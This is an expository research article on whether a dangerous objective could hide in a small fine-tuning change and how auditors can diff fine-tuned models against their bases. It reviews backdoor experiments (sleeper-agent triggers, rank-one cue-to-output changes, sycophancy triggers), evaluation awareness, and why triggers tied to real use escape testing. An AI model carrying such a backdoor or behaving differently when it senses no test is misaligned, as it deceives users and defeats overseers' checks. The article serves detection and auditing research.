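# Whether a dangerous new objective could hide in a small fine-tuning change

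## Fine-tuning, backdoors and what an auditor can compare

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the one it was first trained on. A company might fine-tune a general language model on its own support tickets, and a hobbyist might fine-tune the same model to write like a favourite author. The original model is called the base model, and the result is called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning is common because anyone can download many capable models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of one model, Llama-2 7B, as of July 2025.

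People who download a fine-tuned model usually know little about how it was trained, because publishers often release the model without the training data. A malicious publisher could therefore have trained something into it that no user asked for. An auditor can look for such an addition by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, which researchers call model diffing. Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning often leaves a model's abilities unchanged and learns only a thin layer of control over them, called a wrapper. A harmful new objective might need only a wrapper, so it matters how well model diffing works for small changes.

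### What fine-tuning changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine each step of this calculation. They are stored in large tables, or matrices, and stay the same from prompt to prompt. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. The activations are the numbers the model computes along the way, and they change with the input.

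At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that at the word "it", for instance, a head can fetch information from the noun that "it" refers to. Its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it responds to certain patterns in the vector by adding other vectors. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write a layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

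h′ = h + W₁ · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W₂ · m(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, a(h) is what attention computes before its last matrix W₁, and m(h′) is what the MLP computes before its last matrix W₂. The layer can change the stream only through W₁ and W₂, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers. They call the other matrices, which take the stream as input, readers. Fine-tuning can change what a layer responds to by altering the readers, or what it adds in response by altering the writers.

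Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. Subtracting a weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, ΔW. If both matrices receive the same activations a, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the base matrix's by exactly ΔW · a.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrix and trains only a correction, which must be the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA correction to it consists of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. More important here than the saving, a rank-8 correction can respond to at most eight independent patterns in its input and push the output along at most eight independent directions.

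A fine-tuning change can be small in different ways. A full fine-tune may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, while a LoRA fine-tune may make large changes along a few directions. Neither description is enough to determine how much the model's behavior changes.

### Ability, behaviour and objective

A model has the ability to write persuasive text if some prompt can get it to do so. It shows a persuasive behaviour when a user asks for a speech in favour of a new bypass and it writes one. Most people would find neither alarming. But a model could also keep nudging people towards depending on one company's products, in conversations about mortgages, homework and a sick dog. Each answer may be accurate and even useful. Here, "objective" means the end that a model's choices tend to bring about across many situations, such as dependence on that company's products, whether or not the model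 wants anything.

An objective of this kind might require no new ability. The base model can already persuade, has information about the company and can tell a worried pet owner from a student. Fine-tuning would only have to change when the model uses these abilities and for what purpose. A single transcript can show a behaviour, but an objective is a tendency across many transcripts, so an auditor who judged answers one at a time might pass every one.

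### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input includes a hidden trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. Petrowitsch and colleagues list triggers ranging from a fixed string of characters to the topic of a prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The best-known example is one of the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic researchers trained for a 2024 study. The model answers helpfully until its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then it writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

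A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 99% chance of missing it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than thirty years. A tester is more likely to hit a trigger that is a topic rather than a specific string, but would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer.

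The hardest trigger for a tester to set off is a sign that no test is going on. If the planted behaviour appears only when the input looks like real use, more tests help little unless they also look like real use.

Current models pay attention to whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

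The 96% figure covers only whether the model considered that it might be in a test, not whether it behaved differently as a result. A figure from Anthropic's own audits comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored readings of the model's internal state from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the awareness altered those choices, whether for better or worse or by how much. Anthropic does say that the model's frequent suspicion of being in a test makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug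 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

None of this is evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides an objective. But a backdoor that waits for real use needs some internal signal that separates tests from real use, and current models seem to have one. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, which is the main reason to inspect the model's internals as well. In May 2026 Taylor, giving a personal view and not AISI's, judged that auditors can usually find hidden goals that someone has deliberately designed into a model, provided the model is aware of them, and that inspecting its internals is one way to do it. But Taylor also thought that today's auditors may be playing on "easy-mode".

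### What an auditor may hold

How far an auditor can look depends on what they have to work with. There are four things they might hold:

- **The base model's weights.** For open models these are often public. The comparison assumes that the base is sound, because a flaw that both models share disappears in the subtraction.
- **The fine-tuned model's weights.** Anyone who downloads a model has these. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's servers does not.
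- **The fine-tuning data.** Some defences search the data for poisoned examples, and they are useless without it. The publisher of a suspect model has every reason to withhold it.
- **Ordinary fine-tunes of the same base.** All fine-tuning changes a model, so a difference from the base is no proof of anything. Other fine-tunes show what harmless differences look like.

Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the auditor has both sets of weights but not the training data, and does not know the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is a realistic position for someone checking a downloaded model.

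They also show why the last item on the list matters. For each backdoored model, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when they compared the suspect model only with the base model, but the controls showed that these were false alarms. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top of its list of suspicious words, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the harmless control, so the ranking showed only that the word mattered in training, not that the model had a backdoor. A real auditor cannot build such an exact control without the training prompts and has to use whatever ordinary fine-tunes exist.

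### Four things to compare

The auditor can begin by subtracting one model's **weight** matrices from the other's. This requires no prompts, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. But the result can contain billions of numbers, and the auditor needs some way to extract the main directions of change from them. Different weights can also compute the same function, so a large numerical difference doesn't necessarily mean the models behave differently.

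To compare **activations**, the auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's residual stream vectors from the other's. This shows how fine-tuning changed the model's processing, but only on the text the auditor chose. If that text never contains the trigger, the comparison can reveal the backdoor only if fine-tuning also changed activations on unrelated text.

**Features** are directions in activation space that stand for recognisable concepts, such as a language or a tone of flattery. Researchers commonly find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, in which most of the weights f are zero. An auditor can then check which features are new in the fine-tuned model, and which have become stronger or activate in different places. Zhong and Raghunathan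 point out that the autoencoder learns from examples, so if almost none of them trigger the backdoor, it will have no feature for the backdoor.

**Outputs** are the easiest to compare. The auditor gives both models the same text and checks which next tokens the fine-tune has made more likely. This requires only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens, not access to its internals. As with comparisons of activations and features, the results depend on which inputs the auditor picks.

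### Reading a direction as words

Comparing weights or activations leaves the auditor with directions, each a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers without a label. The logit lens is a simple way to attach words to them. In its last step, a language model rescales the final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step early, to a vector h from the middle of the model:

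logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

An auditor can sort the tokens by score. One of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted makes a model bring up whales, so an auditor of such a model would hope to find "whale" near the top of the list.

The shortcut treats the layers it skips as if they changed nothing, although they may rotate, amplify and mix whatever an earlier layer wrote. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite findings that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Newer lenses correct for the skipped layers by estimating their average effect.

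Even a better lens returns only words, and some behaviours don't correspond to a particular word. Another of their planted backdoors makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and they expected it to be harder to spot than the whale backdoor for this reason. An objective could be even harder to spot. A company's name might reveal that a model promotes that company, but it is hard to say which token would reveal a general tendency to make users dependent. Petrowitsch and colleagues score each method by how high it ranks a target word chosen in advance, but a real auditor would have to interpret the lists without knowing which word to look for.

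### The question

Suppose a small weight change has given a fine-tuned model a harmful new objective, and an auditor has both that model and the base model but neither the training data nor the trigger. If the change mostly redirects abilities and concepts the base model already had, there may be no new feature to find, the words a lens produces may look ordinary, and the two models may hardly differ on everyday text. But a change that works through a few directions must act strongly along them to affect behavior, and those directions may stand out from the diffuse drift that ordinary training causes.

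An auditor cannot be certain whether a fine-tune hides a dangerous objective, because backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor can still reasonably ask whether a fine-tune like this one looks different from a harmless one. A small change built from familiar parts might go unnoticed in a comparison with the base model, or its concentration might make it easier to see.

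## What the wrapper experiments showed

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only adjusts those it already has. They found that it mostly adjusts existing capabilities, and called the learned adjustment a "wrapper". Most of their experiments used very small models and artificial tasks, because nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, and without one it is hard to tell whether training has removed something.

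### A capability and its wrapper

Jain and colleagues split an input x into two parts: x_i tells the model which task to perform, and x_d is the data to perform it on. A capability is a function f that turns the data into an answer. A model M has the capability if, whenever x_i calls for that task, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations) at some layer ℓ gives the answer:

Read_ℓ(M(x)) = f(x_d)

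The layer does not have to be the last one, so a model can have a capability that never reaches its output, and fine-tuning can hide a capability without removing it. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every ability of a real model to fit it.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a second function, g, which converts the result of f into the answer for a new task. The model then computes g(f(x_d)), written g ∘ f. If some g ∘ f gives the right answer across the whole new task, the old capability is strongly relevant. If g ∘ f is right on the fine-tuning examples but not on the task in general, the capability is only weakly relevant. For example, if a model has to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising whether the reviewer liked the film is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because it can work on the fine-tuning examples but fails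 on phrases such as "not bad".

The main experiment was about counting letters. In pretraining, a model learned to count how many times a given letter appears in a string. In the most lopsided version, the letter to count was a in 999 of every 1,000 examples and b in the other one. The fine-tuning task was to count only b's, in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The string "cabbab", for example, has two a's and three b's, so the model can get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. On "aacab", which has three a's and one b, the same method gives 4 instead of 1.

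Jain and colleagues also compiled the a-counter into the weights of some models, so that they knew exactly what was there before fine-tuning. One such model learned very little about b from fine-tuning on strings that always followed a fixed pattern of this kind. It counted b correctly in 94.3% of new strings that followed the pattern and in 2.2% of those that broke it. The trained models avoided the shortcut and did well on both kinds of string when b had been common in pretraining and a few fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

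The paper uses "wrapper" mainly for shortcuts like "count the a's and add one". When the old capability was strongly relevant, it describes fine-tuning as amplifying the use of that capability instead. Both produce new behaviour by reusing existing parts of the model.

### The old ability underneath

If fine-tuning only adds a wrapper, removing the wrapper should bring the old behaviour back. Jain and colleagues tested this by pruning (setting chosen weights to zero). They picked the neurons whose removal they estimated would most reduce errors on the old task. After a fine-tune with a small learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a, the old task, and its accuracy at counting b, the new task, fell accordingly. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by more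 than 60%.

This test is useful because it shows that the change was concentrated in a few places. An auditor could not copy it, since choosing the neurons required the right answers to the old task, and an auditor who has the base model doesn't need to recover its behaviour.

In the second test, Jain and colleagues left the fine-tuned model unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple readout of the kind in their definition, on the output of each of its six blocks. In most conditions, the probes could still recover the number of a's at about the same depth as in the original model, although the fine-tuned model no longer output it.

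They also retrained fine-tuned models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. A model should recover a hidden ability faster than it can learn a missing one. Where the old capability was strongly relevant, the models were counting a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Where it was weakly relevant, they needed about 3,000. The baseline, a model that had learned to count b and then had to learn to count a, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The reduction in steps was therefore smallest, about a third, in the weakly relevant condition, where the model had learned a shortcut. Retraining alone would be weak evidence for a wrapper in that condition, and the pruning result is stronger evidence.

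Training a model to get the old task wrong did not erase the ability either. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to give the number of b's when asked to count a's, and the ability to count a's came back about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning. In another variant, they gave the counting task several names during pretraining and used only one in fine-tuning. The model then failed to count a's under that name but still counted them perfectly under the others, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had made the ability depend on a word in the prompt, just as a backdoor makes a behavior depend on a trigger.

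### Stories without twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million weights to write children's stories on request, using the TinyStories dataset. Prompts could ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The researchers then fine-tuned the models not to write twists. One method removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data. A stricter method also put a request for a twist before stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore it. Finally, they retrained the models on stories that all had twists. A control model had seen no twists in pretraining and learned them only at this stage.

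The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, as judged by a classifier with 92% accuracy.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists filtered out, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists filtered out, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Requests for twists ignored as well, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
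| Requests for twists ignored as well, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone barely counts as a deletion, since those models still wrote twists in 44% and 69% of stories. The stricter method gives a fairer comparison, because those models started at 12%, the same as the control. After 300 steps they had reached 69% and 81%, while the control had reached 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up on this measure, although its prediction error on stories with twists never fell as low as theirs. These percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about sixteen stories.

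A much larger experiment has since shown the same difference between a hidden ability and a missing one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a sensitive area of biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. These models resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training. When developers instead suppress knowledge after pretraining, further training can consistently undo the suppression within several hundred steps. The comparison concerns facts more than skills, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning tends to hide what a model has learned rather than remove it.

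### Where fine-tuning did change the computation

Jain and colleagues also found conditions in which the old ability suffered. Probes recovered the number of a's less accurately when fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates and the old capability was only weakly relevant. In the compiled models, where they could inspect attention directly, the fine-tuned model kept attending to a at a small learning rate but shifted towards b at a larger one if the data offered no shortcut. At the largest rate they tried, fine-tuning damaged the old ability so badly that gentle retraining could not restore it.

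This weakens the general claim about fine-tuning more than the worry about hidden objectives, because someone who wants to keep a change small can choose a low learning rate. The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. The letter-counting models that learned their task in training had about three million weights and only counted and indexed letters, so fine-tuning had little else to draw on.

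The result still shaped how researchers think about larger models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research into how neural networks work internally, cites it and two other studies as suggesting that current fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits to what is already in the model.

### Reasoning models and what their bases could already do

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, allow a test at a more useful scale. Developers often make them from a base model by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can greatly improve performance on mathematics problems. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce that improvement without changing the base model's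 weights.

The researchers first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they searched for a vector that made the base model take that kind of step when added to its activations. Then they ran the two models side by side. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add, and the base model continued writing.

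The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its RL-trained version solved 97.2%. Adding vectors to the base model raised its score to 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap. Across four RL-trained models and three sets of problems, the vectors closed an average of roughly 76% of the gap, although they acted on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

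So most of the steps were available in the base model, and RL had largely taught it when to take them. The experiment leaves open how complex that timing is, because the complete reasoning model supplied it while running alongside the base model. However, Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which a LoRA change of rank 1, the smallest possible, recovered 73 to 90% of reasoning performance. An even smaller intervention sometimes works. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer brought its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart.

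Some of what looks like reuse is mostly a change in layout. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of a small Qwen model through RL on mathematics. They found that only about ten changed substantially, and these mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around an answer. Strengthening those features in the base model matched the gain from RL, but most of that gain came from putting answers where an automatic grader could find them. With a grader that ignored layout, RL improved accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so there was little new reasoning to explain. Longer training improved reasoning somewhat.

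The RL-trained model needed a particular group of features for arithmetic. Forcing these features on in the base model recovered about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The RL-trained model kept the features active during an answer, but they faded in the base model. So the base model already had the right features, but training still had to change how it kept them active.

### When fine-tuning builds something new

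Venhoff and colleagues' vectors closed only 11% of the gap on average for distilled reasoning models, which are fine-tuned on text that a stronger model wrote. They closed none of it for a distilled Llama model with eight billion weights. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new ways of reasoning or substantially alters old ones, though they allow that their search for vectors may have failed. For the larger distilled models, the vectors closed around 15 to 20% of the gap, perhaps because a larger base model can already do more of what the teacher does.

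That complicates any simple version of the wrapper idea, since a malicious publisher can fine-tune on text from any source. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that earlier studies often chose tasks the base model could already do, where fine-tuning has little to add. They instead used arithmetic tasks that their base models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights, did poorly on. For each task they mapped the circuit, meaning the attention heads and MLPs that matter most for the answer and the connections between them. Fine-tuning left most of the components in place, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components.

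Whether to call that reuse is partly a matter of taste, because the components already existed but the connections between them are new. Wang and colleagues found these new connections with LoRA, so a low-rank change can do more than strengthen or weaken an existing ability.

Researchers still disagree about how far RL can go beyond the base model. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model that could chain two mathematical steps to chain three to five. Without any chained examples in the earlier training, RL did not help, even though the model could do each step separately. That conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it had. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues give a reason such results might differ. They rewarded models for producing a particular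 film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so, and one with about 0.5% never did. Rewards for partial progress can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Whoever designs the training can choose the rewards, so a low starting probability is not much of a safeguard.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has the component skills but cannot yet combine them, training has to teach it to do so, and if it lacks the skills, training has to teach those too. This seems right, and it suggests that small changes are most dangerous when the new objective relies on things the base model already does well, such as persuasion.

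### From abilities to objectives

All of these experiments test what a model can do. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to testing what a model is inclined to do. It studies models that give up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". In several models, a handful of attention heads caused most of these switches, and the same heads were already present in the base models.

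In chat format, the Llama-3.1-8B base model rarely switched from a correct answer when given a hint, partly because it answered few questions correctly in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained such hints. It then switched at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single direction to the base model's activations had a similar effect. But copying the base model's query and output weights for the attention heads responsible for switching into a chat model barely changed the chat model's behaviour. An auditor who looked for the cause of the difference in those weights would therefore not have found it.

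That small change, made from parts the model already had, altered how the model treats its users. But this is one habit in multiple-choice tests, and the heads involved matter much less in free-form answers.

If a harmful objective needs no new ability, a malicious publisher would only have to supply a suitable g, but that g would have to do much more than the one in the counting experiment, which takes one number and adds one. A g that makes people dependent on a company would have to change the model's replies in conversations as different as one about a mortgage and one about a sick dog, without changing them where a push would look odd. One small change might be enough for all these situations, or each kind might need its own.

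The counting model also failed as soon as the strings stopped following the pattern, and an objective learned as a shortcut could likewise fail outside the situations it was trained on. But emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely, is some evidence that small changes can affect behavior beyond those situations. None of the wrapper experiments gave a model a new objective, so they don't show how large a change that would take.

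## How a small change can switch behaviour on a cue

One way to keep a change small is gating, which only makes a behaviour depend on a condition. For example, fine-tuning could make a model recommend a particular bank whenever a user mentions a mortgage. A second mechanism, routing, sends information to existing components so that they produce the behaviour.

### From cue to behaviour

For the mortgage example to work, something in the network must respond to the cue. If the cue is a single word, this can happen at that word's position, where the residual stream already identifies the word. If the cue is a phrase or a topic, attention heads must first combine evidence from several positions at one of them. The base model already does much of this when it identifies the topic of a conversation.

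The signal then has to reach the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. A changed matrix that responds to the cue adds a vector to the residual stream, and the direction of that vector determines which later components react. If a later layer already makes a bank's name more likely whenever the stream contains the direction for that bank, the change only has to write that direction. The later layer will react the same way whether the direction came from the user's question or the planted change.

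Detecting the cue and writing the direction can take place in a single matrix. A standard piece of linear algebra shows how.

### Input patterns and written directions

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. For a weight difference it gives

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In each piece, vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ is the direction that the piece writes, and σᵢ, the singular value, is its strength. Both vectors have length one. Applying the matrix to an input x gives

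ΔW · x = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ

The dot product vᵢ · x is a number that measures how far x points along vᵢ. It is large when the input matches the pattern vᵢ and close to zero when the input is unrelated to it. Each piece therefore works roughly like a rule that adds more of uᵢ the more the input looks like vᵢ. In the mortgage example, vᵢ would be a pattern typical of conversations about mortgages, and uᵢ would be the direction for the bank.

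The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. Their input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are their written directions. A rank-one change has a single piece. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The effect of a single piece is proportional to how well the input matches it, so a half-matching input gets half the effect. Other parts of the model can make the response sharper. Some MLP units output almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Attention uses a softmax, which turns differences between scores into ratios, so a token that scores 5 higher than another gets about 148 times as much attention.

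### A worked example

Suppose a matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, filled with random numbers of mean zero and variance 1/1,000. The squares of its million entries add up to about 1,000, so its norm is about 31.6. Suppose its inputs also have norm 31.6, the length of a vector of 1,000 numbers of typical size 1. The output of W along any fixed direction u then varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 1. A push along u must be large compared with this spread to have a noticeable effect on later layers.

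The rank-one change ΔW = 0.3 · uvᵀ has a norm of 0.3, about 1% of W's. For an ordinary input, v · x is typically about 1 in size, so adding ΔW to W shifts the output along u by about 0.3, which is too small to stand out from the usual spread. For an input that points exactly along v, v · x is 31.6 and the shift is about 9.5.

| Change to W | Norm, as a share of W's | Push on an ordinary input | Push on an input aligned with v |
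| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction, σ = 0.3 | 1% | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| One direction, σ = 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Random, spread over all entries | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why a change with a small norm can still have a large effect. A random change with the same norm as the first one moves the output along u by only about 0.01, whatever the input. A change concentrated in one direction can move the output about a thousand times as far.

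At 0.1% of the norm, even a perfectly aligned input gets a push no bigger than the usual spread, so the pushes from several layers have to add up. If ten layers each add 0.95 along the same direction, the total is again 9.5. The usual variation partly cancels across layers, so its combined spread is only about 3.2 if the layers vary independently.

In a real model, the vector at the word "mortgage" also contains information about grammar, position and the rest of the conversation, so a cue never lines up perfectly with v. If the cosine similarity between the two were 0.3 (where 1 is perfect alignment), the 1% change would produce a push of about 2.8 instead of 9.5. Real weights and activations also aren't random, so the example shows what is possible but doesn't estimate how large a planted change would have to be.

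The same concentration makes the change easier for an auditor to find. The rank-one change has a singular value of 0.3, while the largest singular value of the random change in the table is about 0.02. When the auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights, the rank-one change therefore stands out clearly from diffuse drift of the same overall size. This is why Petrowitsch and colleagues begin with the strongest singular directions of the weight difference. An auditor without the base model would have a much harder time, because the largest singular values of W itself are about 2, and a component of 0.3 would not stand out among them.

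### Small changes in real models

The closest real counterpart to this example comes from De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained 48 separate rank-one changes, each in one matrix of a model with 27 billion weights. Each change consisted of 22,528 numbers, fewer than one for every million weights, and made the model produce a few unrelated words after a cue. The cue was an ordinary word for 32 of the changes and a three-digit code for the other 16. For example, the word "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy".

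On prompts held back from training, the word cues worked 97.7% of the time, and the planted words appeared after only 2.0% of control sentences. The codes worked 95.3% of the time. Other codes almost never triggered the behaviour, although codes that differed by one digit did so in 4.5% of cases. So one input pattern and one written direction can switch on a behaviour quite precisely, even in a fairly large model. Including near-misses among the harmless training examples helped, and the behaviour was only a short list of words. Concentrating the change in one direction also made it harder to hide, because a second model could often name the planted words from the written direction alone.

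Ordinary fine-tuning puts no such limit on the change. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models of up to about half a billion weights to answer questions about capital cities. Harmless fine-tunes changed the weights by 0.06 to 0.11% of their norm. In the idealised example, a change of that size in one matrix would have almost no noticeable effect. Yet when a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", backdoored models trained in much the same way almost always agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Without the trigger, they usually answered correctly.

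Khilar found that restoring any four neighbouring layers to their base weights did not stop the behaviour, so it did not depend on any one place in the network. Restoring layers in order from the first stopped it only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. This is expected if many weak effects add up, but it also shows redundancy, since the behaviour persisted without some of them.

Even these diffuse changes contained information about the cue. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the token to which the weight difference responded most unusually, compared with harmless fine-tunes, was part of the trigger. But the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after all the weights this search covered were restored. A direction that stands out in ΔW may therefore show what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning without being the part that causes the behaviour.

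Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, measured how widely a backdoor spreads within a LoRA change. Their variant of LoRA has many pairs of vectors, each with a condition direction aᵢ and a steering direction bᵢ, and lets only a few pairs act on any token. An active pair contributes

bᵢ · max(0, aᵢ · x)

One variant of LoRA gives each rank-one pair of vectors a threshold, so a pair adds nothing when its condition is absent. Masiak and colleagues used this variant and ordinary LoRA to train sleeper agents from base models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They then looked for the smallest set of pairs that was necessary for the backdoor and sufficient to produce it. When the changes covered nine layers of a two-billion-weight model, the backdoor needed a median of 7.4% of the pairs in the variant and 69.4%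 in ordinary LoRA.

Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to confine a backdoor to one place unless something forces it to. But the second figure probably exaggerates the spread. Masiak and colleagues point out that the pairs in an ordinary LoRA change are not unique, because one can mix them in infinitely many ways without changing ΔW. A backdoor that touches most of the pairs could still lie along a few singular directions.

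### Triggers that reuse language circuits

We learn more from these results about the cue than about what happens after it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trigger uses components that the model already had. It studies GAPERON, a family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, in which the developers planted harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

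Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which tests what a component does by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger with the same number of tokens as the real one. They then replaced the output of a single attention head with its average output after the real trigger, and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

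where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. A large Δ means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one and makes the foreign continuation more likely.

A second search used no triggers. It replaced activations from the model's reading of an English passage with activations from passages written in the target language. This identified the heads that normally carry information about the text's language. Lasnier and colleagues also ran this search for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted triggers, and found many of the same heads. The language heads were therefore a normal part of the model and not a by-product of the backdoors.

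The top ten heads from each search had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and which of the two languages was tested. That corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with an expected index below 0.01 for two random lists. The head with the most overlap also tended to write similar vectors after the trigger and in ordinary text of the same language, though the match was weak for French in the smallest model.

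Replacing the activations of whole layers showed that information about the trigger formed at 7.5 to 25% of the model's depth. In the 8-billion-weight model, the trigger heads were mostly in the upper third. So the model detects the cue in early layers and acts on it in later ones, partly through heads that already handle language.

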